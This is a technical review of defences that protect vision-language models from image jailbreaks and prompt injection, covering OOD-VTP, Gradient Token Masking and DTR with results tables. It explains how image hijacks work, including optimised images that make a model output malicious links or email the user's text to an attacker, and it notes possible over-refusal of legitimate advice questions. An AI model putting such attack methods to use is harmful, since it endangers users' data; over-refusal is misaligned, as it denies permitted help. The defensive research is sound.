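Gu and colleagues report the refuse-to-answer rate (RAR), based on phrases such as "I am sorry", and a harmless output rate (HOR). GPT-5 mini grades each answer from 0 to 5, and HOR counts only answers graded 1, in which the model declined or steered the conversation towards something permitted. Grades 2 to 5 run from cautious general information to full compliance. A grade of 0 means the model missed the harmful request and gave an irrelevant answer.

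The zero grade improves on the attack success rate used in SafePTR's tests, where a confused answer could pass as a safe one. In a check on 100 answers, HOR agreed with human labels 96% of the time and RAR 89%.

| Model | Benchmark | RAR: undefended (%) | RAR: OOD-VTP (%) | HOR: undefended (%) | HOR: OOD-VTP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | FigStep | 19.0 | 31.5 | 20.3 | 34.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | HADES | 8.5 | 30.0 | 60.8 | 72.3 |
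| Qwen2.5-VL | MM-SafetyBench | 33.7 | 39.5 | 38.9 | 44.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Average | 20.4 | 33.7 | 40.0 | 50.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | Average | 15.5 | 24.4 | 26.1 | 32.8 |

With OOD-VTP, about half of Qwen2.5-VL's answers still fail the harmlessness test. Some of these are misreadings or cautious generalities rather than harmful answers, but the defence is modest.

The refusal figures probably overstate how much OOD-VTP improves safety. More than half of the average rise in RAR comes from HADES, where the undefended model seldom refused but already gave harmless answers 61% of the time. OOD-VTP raised refusals there by 21.5 points but harmless answers by only 11.5 points, so many of the new refusals probably replaced answers that were already harmless.

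The LLaVA-OneVision results fit the hypothesis less well. Average pooling, which blends neighbouring visual tokens regardless of whether they match the text, reached an average HOR of 31.9%, compared with 32.8% for OOD-VTP. The reported rates for this model also correspond to whole numbers of answers out of all 500 FigStep questions and all 750 HADES questions, so they seem to include the questions Gu and colleagues used to choose the layer.

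Someone running a model can't know which attack will come next, so they can't choose a layer to suit it. Gu and colleagues therefore also tested layer 14 throughout, and they describe the results from layers tuned to each attack as an upper bound. These are the refusal rates.

| Model | Benchmark | Undefended (%) | Layer 14 (%) | Tuned layer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | FigStep | 19.0 | 30.5 | 31.5 |
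| Qwen2.5-VL | MM-SafetyBench | 33.7 | 35.6 | 39.5 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | FigStep | 16.4 | 26.4 | 30.0 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | MM-SafetyBench | 23.3 | 25.2 | 31.4 |

Most of the gain on FigStep remains, but on MM-SafetyBench only a third of the gain remains for Qwen2.5-VL and a quarter for LLaVA-OneVision. The comparison leaves out HADES, which had the largest rise in refusals. Layer 14 is also outside the range that worked on HADES.

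The hypothesis also predicts fewer hallucinations, but the evidence for this is mixed. OOD-VTP reduced the share of Qwen2.5-VL's captions that mention an object that is not in the image from 23.4% to 15.4%. Accuracy on HallusionBench, a test of visual illusions and false beliefs about images, rose from 59.7% to 60.5% on Qwen2.5-VL but fell from 52.7% to 51.7% on LLaVA-OneVision.

### Why the perturbation test says little

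Gu and colleagues also tested perturbation attacks, using images that Wang, Wang and Zhang (2024), in *Steering Away from Harm*, had optimised against the older Qwen2-VL, where they succeeded 67% to 76% of the time. Undefended Qwen2.5-VL already refused 90% to 93% of the requests, and OOD-VTP raised this to between 97% and 99%. The percentages fit a set of 104 requests, so OOD-VTP added four to nine refusals per setting.

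This failure to transfer is expected. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) attacked and evaluated more than 40 models and found that images optimised against one rarely worked on another. The requests are harmful in plain text, and Qwen2-VL gave no harmful answers to them when they came with ordinary photographs. A refusal rate above 90% may therefore just be Qwen2.5-VL's normal response to such requests when the image has no effect.

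A second set of transferred images, from an attack called FORCE, has the same problem. The attack succeeded against the undefended model 11.0% of the time on one set of requests and 2.7% on another. OOD-VTP reduced both rates to zero, but so did FastV, a method designed for speed that made FigStep attacks more successful.

### The choice of tokens and the choice of layer

To test whether the distance matters, Gu and colleagues deleted the furthest tokens, the nearest tokens or a random selection. On both jailbreaks and hallucinations, deleting the furthest tokens worked best, random deletion came second, and deleting the nearest did considerable damage.

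But this pattern would also appear if the furthest tokens were merely the least useful. A model scores better on both RAR and HOR when it recognises a harmful request and declines it. Deleting the tokens the text attends to most removes information the model needs to recognise the request, so refusals should fall whether or not the other tokens are out of distribution.

Comparing OOD-VTP with FastV helps to separate the effect of how tokens are ranked from the effect of the layer where they are removed. FastV, introduced in *An Image is Worth 1/2 Tokens After Layer 2* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), also drops the visual tokens that receive the least attention, but does so after layer 2. With standard FastV, Qwen2.5-VL refused none of the FigStep prompts. When Gu and colleagues moved FastV to layers 13 to 17, the refusal rate rose to 29.5%, against 32.5% for OOD-VTP. The two methods differed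 clearly only when they deleted 75% of the tokens. On HADES, where the search had also put OOD-VTP at layer 2, the harmless output rates were almost identical (72.3% for OOD-VTP and 72.6% for FastV).

Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the layer where tokens are deleted, and less from the new distance. The layer may also explain part of the conflict with Wang and colleagues' results, although they used a different model and counted harmful answers instead of refusals.

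A middle layer could help because the text tokens already hold some of the visual information by then. In *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) swapped hidden states between pairs of images to trace where the answer came from. For questions about spatial relations, the visual information had moved into the question's tokens by the middle layers, but when the task was to name an object, it usually went directly from the image tokens to the last token.

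If a harmful request moves into the text tokens in the same way, the model can still recognise it after the deletion. One of Gu and colleagues' examples suggests that this happens. After 75% of the visual tokens were deleted, including many that covered the harmful words, the model's refusal still named the creation of counterfeit certificates, so the model had evidently read the words before the deletion. This explanation resembles the account of SafePTR in which the model must recognise a request to refuse it, and it does not require the deleted tokens to be out of distribution.

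### Does low attention mean a poor fit?

An image patch can get little attention even when it is familiar to the language model. A patch of sky, for example, may get little because the question is about a car. Attention is also biased towards later positions, and therefore towards the lower part of the image, whatever it shows. *Attention Debiasing for Token Pruning in Vision–Language Models* corrects this bias. FigStep prints its harmful phrase above the empty numbered lines, so position alone might lead OOD-VTP to delete more of the phrase than of the list. Moving the phrase to the bottom of the image would test this conjecture.

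Visual tokens that receive high attention don't necessarily fit the text well either. OOD-VTP would keep attention sinks, and *See What You Are Told* (2025) finds that these sinks also occur among visual tokens irrelevant to the question.

Gu and colleagues concede that their distance measure is a proxy for ranking tokens and does not prove that a token is out of distribution. To check it without using attention scores, they averaged the hidden states of the last half of the text and computed each visual token's cosine similarity to that average. At layers 13, 15 and 17 of Qwen2.5-VL, the tokens that OOD-VTP would delete were less similar to the text than those it would keep.

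This is useful evidence that the ranking tracks some kind of match with the text, but it isn't fully independent of attention. When a text token attends to a visual token, it takes in part of that token's content, which can make the two more alike. The reference is also the text of one particular prompt, so a visual token can differ from a question about cars and still be an entirely normal input for a language model. The check deletes 25% of the tokens, whereas the main FigStep and HADES results come from deleting 75%.

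*LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) casts doubt on the larger figure. It compared visual tokens with the hidden states of words in a large collection of captions. Across 15 models and the layers studied, an AI judge found that 68% of visual tokens had a nearby word that described the image patch or something related to it. If roughly two thirds of visual tokens match relevant words, a rule that deletes three quarters of all visual tokens must remove many that fit. The paper also found that visual tokens in the early layers best match text from the middle layers. A same-layer cosine check could therefore mislead at layers 2 to 5, where the search often placed OOD-VTP.

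Gu and colleagues' distance also has a problem in the deeper layers, where it grows again. *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM* (2026) reports that image and text representations move closer together through the layers and merge by the last ones, in models that feed visual tokens into the language model's input sequence. In the deeper layers, at least, attention therefore doesn't track how similar the representations are.

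### Adding a safety prompt

OOD-VTP alone is much weaker than AdaShield, the prompting defence. On FigStep with Qwen2.5-VL, refusals rose from 19.0% to 31.5% with OOD-VTP and to 72.0% with AdaShield. Combining the two raised refusals to 93.8%.

Combining OOD-VTP with AdaShield reduces unrefused attacks more than their separate effects would suggest. OOD-VTP alone cut the share of attacks that the model did not refuse by about 15%, from 81.0% to 68.5%. The same proportional cut on top of AdaShield would have left about 24% unrefused, but only 6.2% remained. Perhaps deleting visual tokens gives the safety prompt a larger share of the model's attention, a possibility that SafePTR's results also left open. If so, OOD-VTP may be more useful for strengthening the effect of instructions than for removing harmful tokens.

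A refusal rate this high may partly reflect over-refusal. If the tested questions keep FigStep's mix, three in ten ask for legal, financial or health advice. At a rate of 93.8%, the model refused at least 79% of those, even if it refused all the other questions. Gu and colleagues did not measure over-refusal, either for OOD-VTP alone or for the combination.

### What the deletion costs

The table shows how Qwen2.5-VL's scores change with the share of tokens that OOD-VTP deletes. The loss is largest on OCRBench, a set of 1,000 questions about reading text in images. MMStar is another test of general ability.

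| Share deleted | FigStep RAR (%) | OCRBench | MME | MMStar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.0 | 861 | 2295 | 55.8 |
| 25% | 25.5 | 855 | 2310 | 54.0 |
| 50% | 29.3 | 827 | 2306 | 54.3 |
| 75% | 31.5 | 753 | 2302 | 52.2 |

Removing 75% of the visual tokens seems a worse trade-off than removing 50%. It raises the refusal rate by 2.3 points but lowers the OCRBench score by another 74 points. Gu and colleagues suggest removing a smaller share for tasks that involve reading text in images.

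The steady MME score is weak evidence that the model still processes images well. In *Are We Using the Right Benchmark*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) shrank the images given to Qwen2-VL until they produced a quarter of the usual tokens. MME fell only from 2306 to 2259, while OCRBench fell from 80.7% to 64.9%. Most MME questions evidently don't need fine detail. The timing of the deletion probably also helps keep the score steady, since *STAR* (2025) reports that pruning at intermediate layers preserves performance better than pruning early.

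AdaShield lowers the MME score more, to 2242, and the combination lowers it to 2200, about 4% below the undefended model. OOD-VTP also lowers scores, but it cuts computation by about 35% and raises the speed of Qwen2.5-VL from 112 to 139 tokens per second, whereas SafePTR slows answers slightly.

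## Finding the critical tokens of an optimised image by gradients: Gradient Token Masking

For perturbation attacks, Gu and colleagues used only images optimised against other models. *Localize and Neutralize*, presented at ICML 2026, tests Gradient Token Masking (GTM) on images optimised against the protected model itself. GTM uses gradients, as the attacker does, to find the visual tokens with the most influence on the answer, then sets those tokens to zero.

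### How an optimised image controls a model

The attacker in a jailbreak is usually the user, whereas in prompt injection the user is the victim of someone else who has planted an instruction in material the model processes, such as a picture on a web page. *Image Hijacks* (Bailey, Ong and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated both kinds of attack on a 13-billion-parameter LLaVA model. One image made the model answer every request with an invitation to download a file from a malicious site (the specific-string attack). Another made it copy the user's text into a command that emails that text to the attacker (the leak-context attack).

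To build such an image, the attacker chooses a target answer and adjusts the pixels to make that answer more probable. Bailey and colleagues did this over 52,000 ordinary instructions so that one image would work whatever the user asked. In some versions the attacker could change every pixel, but could shift each colour value by at most ε steps out of 255. In others the attacker could change only a square patch, either fixed in place or moved at random. With ε = 8, a change that is hard to see, the specific-string image worked on 99% of new requests.

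*Attention! Your Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated* (2025) generalises this into the Vision-language model Manipulation Attack (VMA), which steers the output token by token. Its uses include hijacking, privacy breaches and denial of service, where the model refuses normal requests.

### Masking one part of the image at a time

The GTM paper masked a small window of visual tokens, checked whether the attack still worked, and slid the window along the image. It found that the attack's success depended on a few narrow groups of tokens. SafePTR ran a similar test, but moved the window across the model's layers and removed all the image tokens within it.

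Two of the paper's examples, both on Qwen2-VL, differ in how strongly they show that an attack is concentrated in part of the image. In the first, the attacker could change only a 100-pixel patch, so the attack had to be concentrated there. In the second, a jailbreak image with ε = 64, the attacker could change every pixel, so the concentration is a real finding. It is also evidence against the idea that optimised images are so fragile that any damage breaks them. If they were, masking most parts of the image would have worked equally well.

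Chen and colleagues also attribute unsafe behaviour to a small fraction of tokens, but they mainly studied harmful content that a person could see in the image. The critical tokens of an optimised image need not show anything harmful.

### What a gradient reveals about a token

Trying every window on every input would be far too slow, so GTM estimates each token's influence from a gradient. Write *e<sub>j</sub>* for the vector of visual token *j* as it enters the language model, *x* for the user's text and *t*<sub>1</sub>, …, *t<sub>l</sub>* for the attacker's target answer. The attacker tries to minimise

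$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{l}\log \pi(t_i \mid x, t_1,\dots,t_{i-1}, e_1,\dots,e_n)$$

where π is the probability that the model assigns to the next token. A small change δ to token *j* changes this loss by about δ · ∇<sub>e<sub>j</sub></sub>*L*. The length of the gradient is therefore the most that the loss can change per unit of change in that token. If it is large, the attack is sensitive to the token.

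The gradient's length is only a guide to what masking a token will do. It gives the effect of a small change in the worst direction, while masking sets the token to zero, which is a large change in one particular direction.

The defender also can't compute *L*, because only the attacker knows the target. *Computational Safety for Generative AI* (2025) describes Token Highlighter, an earlier defence for text models that uses a likely jailbreak opening, such as "Sure, here's", as the target. It computes the gradient of that phrase's loss with respect to each prompt token and shrinks the token vectors with the largest gradients. Such an opening is a suitable guess for jailbreaks, but a prompt injection can be designed to produce any text. The defender could let the model write its full answer and use that as the target, but would then have to generate a possibly malicious answer and compute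 gradients through all of it.

Using only the first token of the answer takes less compute. One forward pass gives that token's probability, and one backward pass gives the gradient for every visual token.

### When the attacked answer begins normally

The first-token gradient works poorly if the attacked and normal answers start with the same word. Suppose a user asks for a description of a photograph. The normal answer begins with "The", and the attacker's target is "The full guide is at", followed by a web address. The GTM paper calls this problem token alignment.

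Let *z<sub>w</sub>* be the model's score for word *w* before the softmax, and τ the shared first word. The gradient is

$$\nabla_{e_j}\log\pi(\tau) = \nabla_{e_j} z_\tau - \sum_w \pi(w)\,\nabla_{e_j} z_w$$

When the model is almost certain of τ, the sum is almost equal to ∇*z*<sub>τ</sub>, so the two terms nearly cancel. With only two candidate words, the result is (1 − π(τ)) times the difference between their gradients. This leaves 40% of the difference when the model is 60% certain of τ, and 0.1% when it is 99.9% certain.

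*Localize and Neutralize* goes further and argues that the small gradient that remains reflects the model's ordinary preference for "The" and carries almost no information about the attack. In the proof, the gradient for the attacked image equals the gradient for the clean image plus an error that grows with the size of the perturbation. But the clean gradient is also close to zero, so the error, which depends on the attack, could be as large or larger. The first-token gradient could therefore be small and still identify the critical tokens.

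### Measuring the length of the last hidden state

GTM avoids the cancellation by leaving probabilities out. It takes *h*<sub>1</sub>, the last-layer hidden state from which the model predicts the first word, and scores each visual token by how strongly it affects the length of that vector:

$$s_j = \big\lVert \nabla_{e_j} \lVert h_1\rVert \big\rVert = \frac{1}{\lVert h_1\rVert}\,\Big\lVert \Big(\frac{\partial h_1}{\partial e_j}\Big)^{\!\top} h_1 \Big\rVert$$

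This score, the Hidden-State Gradient Norm, requires no target. It also doesn't vanish when the model is certain of the first word.

A two-dimensional example shows what the score measures. Let *h*<sub>1</sub> be (3, 4), which has length 5. A small change to one visual token moves it by (0.06, 0.08), and the length rises to 5.1. An equally small change to another token moves it twice as far, by (−0.16, 0.12), but this movement is perpendicular to *h*<sub>1</sub>, so the length only rises to about 5.004. GTM would rank the first token well above the second.

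The length of the last hidden state may not be the right thing to measure. Vicuna and Qwen2 rescale this state to a standard size before they score the possible words, so its direction determines the prediction. If GTM uses the state before rescaling, its score measures a quantity that the model then discards. The score may still work, since a token with a strong effect on the network is likely to change both length and direction.

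### The ranking theorem

The paper's main theoretical result is that this score ranks tokens in the same order as the gradient of the attacker's full loss. For some constant *C* > 0,

$$\lVert\nabla_{e_j}L\rVert = C\,s_j + O(\epsilon)$$

where ε is now a bound on how far the attack moves the image's embeddings. Tokens whose scores differ by less than the error term can swap places.

The theorem rests on seven assumptions. It assumes that the model is nearly certain of the first word, that the attacker's target begins with that word, and that the attack changes the embeddings only slightly while making the target much more probable. The model must also respond smoothly and almost linearly to changes near the attacked image. The last assumption is that the direction in *h*<sub>1</sub> that matters most for the later words is the direction of *h*<sub>1</sub> itself.

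Local linearity is a strong assumption here. Any smooth function is nearly linear over a short enough distance, but an attack has to turn an ordinary answer into the attacker's text, and masking moves a token all the way to zero. The tests also include unrestricted images and patches, where nothing keeps the change in the embeddings small. The loss also falls from a high value to nearly zero as the attack succeeds, and then it must level off. When the model gives every word in the target a probability near one, the full gradient cancels just as the first-token gradient does. The theorem's ideal ranking may therefore be least informative for the most successful attacks.

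The proof also assumes that the later words depend on the image mainly through *h*<sub>1</sub>, which is not true in these models. Each new word gets image information through the keys and values stored at every layer, and no later word attends to the last layer's output at an earlier position. *h*<sub>1</sub> and the later words may well be correlated, because they depend on many of the same earlier hidden states, but correlation is much weaker than the dependence the proof assumes.

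The theorem depends mostly on the assumption that the two directions coincide, which the proof doesn't derive. LLaVA-1.5-7B's hidden states have 4,096 dimensions, and two unrelated directions in a space of that size typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.016. The case for GTM rests on its experiments, although the abstract calls the theorem a "theoretical guarantee".

### From scores to a mask

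GTM runs the image and the text through the model once, computes the length of *h*<sub>1</sub>, and sends the gradient back to the visual tokens. It sets the 5% of visual tokens with the highest scores to zero, about 29 of 576 for LLaVA-1.5, and the model then answers from the masked input. GTM does not mask text tokens or restore any masked tokens later. The rate is 5% because masking more barely lowered the attack success rate (ASR) further but reduced the model's ordinary ability.

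A zeroed token keeps its place in the sequence. In the first layer of a model like Vicuna, its key and value are also zero, so it still takes a share of the attention but contributes nothing. Deleting the token would instead divide its whole share among the other tokens.

### Results by type of attack

The table gives ASR in percent. ECSO is the earlier defence in which the model checks its own answer for harm. DiffPure cleans the image before the model receives it. The VMA rows give the average ASR across five goals: manipulation, privacy breach, watermarking, hijacking and denial of service.

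| Attack | Undefended | ECSO | DiffPure | GTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VMA, Qwen2-VL | 90.5 | 68.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| VMA, Phi-3-Vision | 99.1 | 76.4 | 0.0 | 1.6 |
| VMA, LLaVA-1.5 | 99.6 | 56.7 | 0.0 | 1.3 |
| Specific string, ε from 16 to unlimited | 100 | 34.5–35.5 | 0.0 | 0.0–5.5 |
| Leak context, ε from 16 to unlimited | 67.3–100 | 67.3–99.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Specific string, fixed patch | 100 | 34.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
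| Leak context, fixed patch | 97.3–98.2 | 95.5–97.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Specific string, moving 320-pixel patch | 48.2 | 21.8 | 0.0 | 13.6 |
| Specific string, moving 400-pixel patch | 9.1 | 8.2 | 0.0 | 2.7 |
| Leak context, moving 400-pixel patch | 41.8 | 40.9 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| Jailbreak, ε from 16 to unlimited | 68.2–97.3 | 6.4–13.6 | – | 0.0–0.9 |

The rates are consistent with 110 trials per setting, so 0.9% is a single success. GTM stops nearly all attacks in most settings. ECSO does much worse on prompt injection than on jailbreaks, probably because a web address or a misplaced email command doesn't look harmful when the model reviews its answer.

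For prompt injection, a low ASR doesn't mean that the user got a good answer. Bailey and colleagues counted a specific-string attack as successful only if the output matched the target exactly, so an output with one wrong character in the web address counts as a successful defence.

The moving patch is the clearest exception. At 320 pixels, 48.2% of specific-string attacks succeeded without a defence and 13.6% succeeded despite GTM, which is more than a quarter of the undefended rate. At 400 pixels, the rates were 9.1% and 2.7%, so GTM still left about 30% of the undefended rate. A larger patch gives the attacker more freedom, so the lower undefended rate at 400 pixels suggests poor optimisation. Bailey and colleagues reached 98% or more with their larger moving patches, so GTM may not have been tested against this attack at full strength.

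The patch's size may explain part of the weakness. Each visual token in Qwen2-VL covers 28 by 28 pixels, so a 320-pixel patch spans about 130 tokens. GTM would mask 13 of the 256 tokens in a 448 by 448 pixel image. A patch that has to work at any position probably also repeats its signal, so enough of it survives the masking.

GTM cut ASR from 80–97% to 1–6% on jailbreaks made with two other optimisation methods, APGD and MI-FGSM. JailGuard, a defence that detects attack prompts, did about as well on perturbation jailbreaks but took 25 seconds per answer.

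GTM was less effective when the attacker had also changed the text. On three such attacks, it reduced ASR from 30.9% to 20.9% (BAP), from 98.2% to 24.5% (UMK) and from 99.1% to 10.0% (JPS). CIDER, another defence, reduced ASR further on UMK and JPS, to 0.0% and 4.5%. Altered text can contribute to a jailbreak, and GTM does not mask text.

None of these attacks took the defence into account. The paper's conclusion leaves adaptive attacks to future work, although an appendix tests some and reports an ASR of 31.8%.

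### Does the new score improve on the first-token gradient?

When the attacked and normal answers began with different first tokens, the first-token gradient and GTM's score each left an ASR of 0.91%. When the first tokens matched, ASR was 30.91% with the first-token gradient and 24.55% with GTM's score, a difference of seven attacks in 110 that chance could easily produce.

Better evidence on GTM comes from a larger test of two jailbreaks that steer the start of the answer, UltraBreak and JPS, on the full AdvBench collection of harmful requests.

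| Attack | Undefended (%) | First-token gradient (%) | GTM's score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraBreak | 71.5 | 13.1 | 7.9 |
| JPS | 97.7 | 31.5 | 20.2 |

These rates are consistent with a test set of 520 requests, which makes the JPS gap about 59 attacks. A gap that large is very unlikely to be chance, so the new score does help. But masking by the first-token gradient also stopped about two thirds of the successful JPS attacks and four fifths of the UltraBreak ones. If alignment had removed nearly all information about the attack, as the theory suggests, masking by that gradient should have done much worse, unless masking 5% of the tokens by almost any rule disrupts these two attacks.

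The 24.55% ASR with GTM also means that the abstract's claim that ASR falls to "near zero" does not always hold. An attacker can choose a target that starts like a normal answer.

### DiffPure and the cost of cleaning the whole image

DiffPure reached 0% in every prompt-injection test, better than GTM. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, designed it for image classifiers. It blends the attacked image *x<sub>a</sub>* with random noise η,

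$$x(t^*) = \sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}\,x_a + \sqrt{1-\alpha(t^*)}\,\eta$$

and then uses a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, to remove the noise step by step. A larger *t*\* means a smaller α and more noise. Nie and colleagues prove that adding noise brings the distributions of attacked and clean images closer together, so enough of it drowns out the perturbation. Too much also destroys what the picture shows.

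A classifier can recognise a cat without fine detail, but users ask multimodal models to read labels and add up prices. In one of the GTM paper's examples, the model is asked for the total price of two bottles of wine. It gave the correct answer, $249.98, both with no defence and with GTM, but answered $233.98 after DiffPure had blurred the price list.

DiffPure's zeros, like GTM's, come from tests with attacks that were not designed to counter the defence. *TARO* (2026) reports that a DiffPure variant classified none of the test images from CIFAR-10 correctly under DiffBreak, an attack designed to counter this kind of purification.

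| Method | Time per answer (s) | Graphics memory (GiB) |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 3.28 | 15.66 |
| GTM | 3.50 | 16.96 |
| DiffPure | 7.22 | 18.33 |
| ECSO | 8.87 | 15.66 |

GTM's extra forward and backward pass adds 0.22 seconds, or about 7%. The extra memory holds the intermediate results that the backward pass needs.

GTM reduces the model's ability more than the main text suggests. The main text describes "virtually no performance degradation" on MM-Vet, but the appendix reports a drop from 62.3 to 56.8 on Qwen2-VL, equivalent to about 12 answers. On HR-Bench-4K, which asks about tiny objects in very large images, accuracy fell from 67.6% to 61.8%. GTM's developers say the second loss is no worse than the first, so the defence doesn't especially affect questions about small objects. Still, both losses are substantial for a defence that masks only one token in twenty.

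This may be because GTM scores tokens by their influence on the answer, whether or not that influence is malicious. In a harmless picture, the most influential tokens are probably those that show what the user asked about, and GTM still masks 5% of them. SafePTR also lost ability when it deleted tokens permanently, and recovered it by restoring them.

### Why a legible request can survive

The paper's result tables don't cover FigStep or MM-SafetyBench, where the harmful request is plainly visible in the image. There is little reason to expect GTM to work as well on these benchmarks.

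In the perturbation jailbreaks, the user's text states the harmful request openly, and the optimised image keeps the model from refusing. When GTM disrupts the image's effect, the model's safety training can lead it to refuse. A FigStep image relies on readable words, so it has no hidden signal for GTM to disrupt. Undefended LLaVA-1.5-7B often complies with these images in its normal behaviour, so restoring that behaviour does not reliably stop the attack.

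GTM might still mask some of the writing, since words that determine the answer should get high scores. But a phrase in large letters covers many tokens, and a reader can often fill in a missing letter. In the examples from Gu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL still complied after OOD-VTP had deleted 25% of the tokens, five times the share that GTM masks. If GTM hid the whole phrase, the model would have an empty list to fill in and no reason to refuse.

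Moving patches fall between the two kinds of attack. Bailey and colleagues found that readable words and recognisable objects emerged in these patches during optimisation, although the attack was not designed to produce them. The patches also survived random noise and heavy JPEG compression much better than the subtler perturbations. Bailey and colleagues suggest that the visible features may be what controls the model. If so, GTM's weakest result on image hijacks came from the attack that most resembles ordinary writing.

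## Reweighting or replacing visual tokens instead of deleting them: DTR and Q-MLLM

Gradient Token Masking changes only 5% of an image's visual tokens, but two other defences can change all of them. Dynamic Token Reweighting (DTR) multiplies each token by a factor between zero and one, which it computes separately for each input. Q-MLLM is a retrained model that replaces each token with the closest entry in a fixed list, so small changes to the pixels should leave the chosen entry the same.

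### The refusal direction

*Dynamic Token Reweighting for Robust Vision-Language Models* (DTR) builds on a finding from text-only models that harmful and harmless requests differ along roughly one direction in hidden-state space. Jiang, Liang and colleagues posted the paper in May 2025 and presented it at CVPR 2026.

To find this direction, they run 32 harmful and 32 harmless text prompts through the model and record the hidden state of each prompt's last token at a middle layer. They then subtract one group's average from the other's:

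$$d = \mu_{\text{harmless}} - \mu_{\text{harmful}}$$

They call *d* the refusal direction, although with this sign it points away from refusal. The calculation happens once per model.

An image can push an input along *d*, so that a harmful request looks harmless to the model. To measure this push, one could replace the image with an exact description in words and see how far the last token's hidden state moves. Write *f*(*x*) for that state with the image and *f*(*x̃*) with the description. The safety shift is

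$$\Delta = \frac{(f(x)-f(\tilde{x}))\cdot d}{\lVert d\rVert}$$

ShiftDC, an earlier defence, estimates this shift using a caption and then subtracts it. Captions take time to generate and leave out details such as invisible perturbations. DTR avoids captions by measuring how far reducing the weights of visual tokens alone can move the input back towards refusal.

Jiang and colleagues expected attacks to move back further than ordinary questions, because an attack starts as a harmful request. They compared 100 attacks from HADES with 100 questions from MM-Vet and found a clear gap, which grew with each optimisation step. The two sets also differ in their pictures and question style. Harmless questions about violent or alarming pictures would have been a harder comparison.

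*Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) defines the direction by comparing 50 inputs that jailbroke the model with 50 that the model refused, all from HADES. This captures the difference between successful and failed attacks, but it requires examples of attacks in advance, whereas DTR needs only text prompts.

### What DTR optimises

Write *a* for the list of factors, one per visual token, and *x*(*a*) for the input with its visual tokens scaled. DTR looks for the factors that minimise

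$$L(a) = \frac{f(x(a))\cdot d}{\lVert d\rVert} + \lambda\,\lVert f(x)-f(x(a))\rVert$$

The first term rewards movement towards refusal. The second, a utility term, penalises movement away from the original state to preserve the model's ability to interpret the image. The default λ is 0.1.

All factors start at one. DTR computes how each factor affects *L*, adjusts the factors, and stops after four steps. It can also delete the tokens with the lowest factors from the key-value cache. Jiang and colleagues recommend deleting about 20% of tokens to save time.

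Suppose an image has two visual tokens, one for a pistol and one for a wall that an attacker has perturbed. Two numbers describe the last token's hidden state, the first giving its position along *d* and the second representing all other content. The model refuses when the position is below zero. In this invented example, the text contributes (−0.6, 1.0), the pistol (−0.2, 2.0) and the wall (1.8, 0.4). For simplicity, the contributions add up.

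| Factor for pistol | Factor for wall | Position along *d* | Other content | Distance moved | *L* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 3.4 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 3.38 | 0.07 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 1.44 | 0.34 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.6 | 1.0 | 2.88 | −0.31 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.8 | 3.0 | 1.84 | −0.62 |

The best choice keeps the pistol token and sets the wall token's weight to zero. Removing both tokens also leads to a refusal, but is worse because it destroys most of the other content.

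In one of Jiang and colleagues' examples, a request for steps to make a hand grenade, DTR gives high factors to the tokens that carry the picture's meaning. The model then refuses to explain how to make "an explosive device", so it has recognised the object. SafePTR's and OOD-VTP's results also suggested that a model has to recognise a harmful request to refuse it, and this example fits that explanation. SafePTR would treat the same image in the opposite way, deleting the tokens least similar to a safety instruction, such as those showing a weapon.

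In a real model, the contributions don't simply add up. It is unclear from the equations whether the factor applies to a token's key, its value or both. If it applies to the key, a token with a factor of zero still receives a share of attention, as under Gradient Token Masking. That share can grow if the token's dot product with the query was negative before the factor was applied.

### Why four steps should barely change anything

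The described settings seem too weak to produce DTR's results. Jiang and colleagues use the AdamW optimiser with a learning rate of 0.01. Each of its first few steps changes a factor by about the learning rate, regardless of the gradient's size, so four steps can lower a factor from 1 to about 0.96, as in the second row of the table. But in their experiments with one factor for the whole image, they give 0.1 to 0.5 as the range that triggers refusals.

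The learning-rate ablation makes this stranger. On the strongest HADES attack, LLaVA with the language model Llama 2 has an attack success rate (ASR) of 56.9% without a defence and 15.9% with DTR. At a learning rate of 0.001, where no factor should fall below about 0.996, DTR still lowers ASR to 22.8%. Eviction could have a much larger effect than such small changes, but Jiang and colleagues report that ASR hardly changes as the share of tokens DTR evicts varies from none to half.

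The utility term raises a similar problem. If the hidden state moves a distance *s* towards refusal and a distance *t* sideways, *L* changes by

$$-s + \lambda\sqrt{s^2+t^2}$$

When λ is at least 1, this can never be negative, so it is best to leave every factor at one. But the appendix reports an ASR of 25.0% with λ at 100. The penalty's gradient is undefined at the starting point, and software usually sets it to zero there, so the first step follows only the first term. Even so, the factors should stay very close to one.

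Perhaps small changes to several hundred tokens add up when they all act in the same direction, as small pixel changes do in a perturbation attack. Alternatively, the code may differ from the description. The printed algorithm uses plain gradient descent, where a steep gradient could produce much larger steps. A run with every factor fixed at one and everything else unchanged would show how much of the protection comes from the reweighting.

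The utility term also has little effect on utility. The average MM-Vet score was 38.3 without the term and 38.5 with the default setting. At λ = 0.1, the term allows any movement as long as more than a tenth of it is towards refusal. Stopping early probably does more to preserve the image's meaning.

### DTR's results

The table gives ASR in percent for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The average covers all ten kinds of attack that Jiang and colleagues tested on this model.

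| Attack | Undefended | ShiftDC | AdaShield | DTR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HADES, picture and perturbation | 75.3 | 61.3 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| HADES, picture, perturbation and writing | 80.8 | 32.4 | 10.3 | 9.1 |
| MM-SafetyBench, picture and writing | 78.2 | 14.5 | 11.8 | 9.1 |
| JailBreakV, random noise | 56.5 | 25.5 | 17.4 | 15.2 |
| JailBreakV, blank image | 47.3 | 29.1 | 9.1 | 7.3 |
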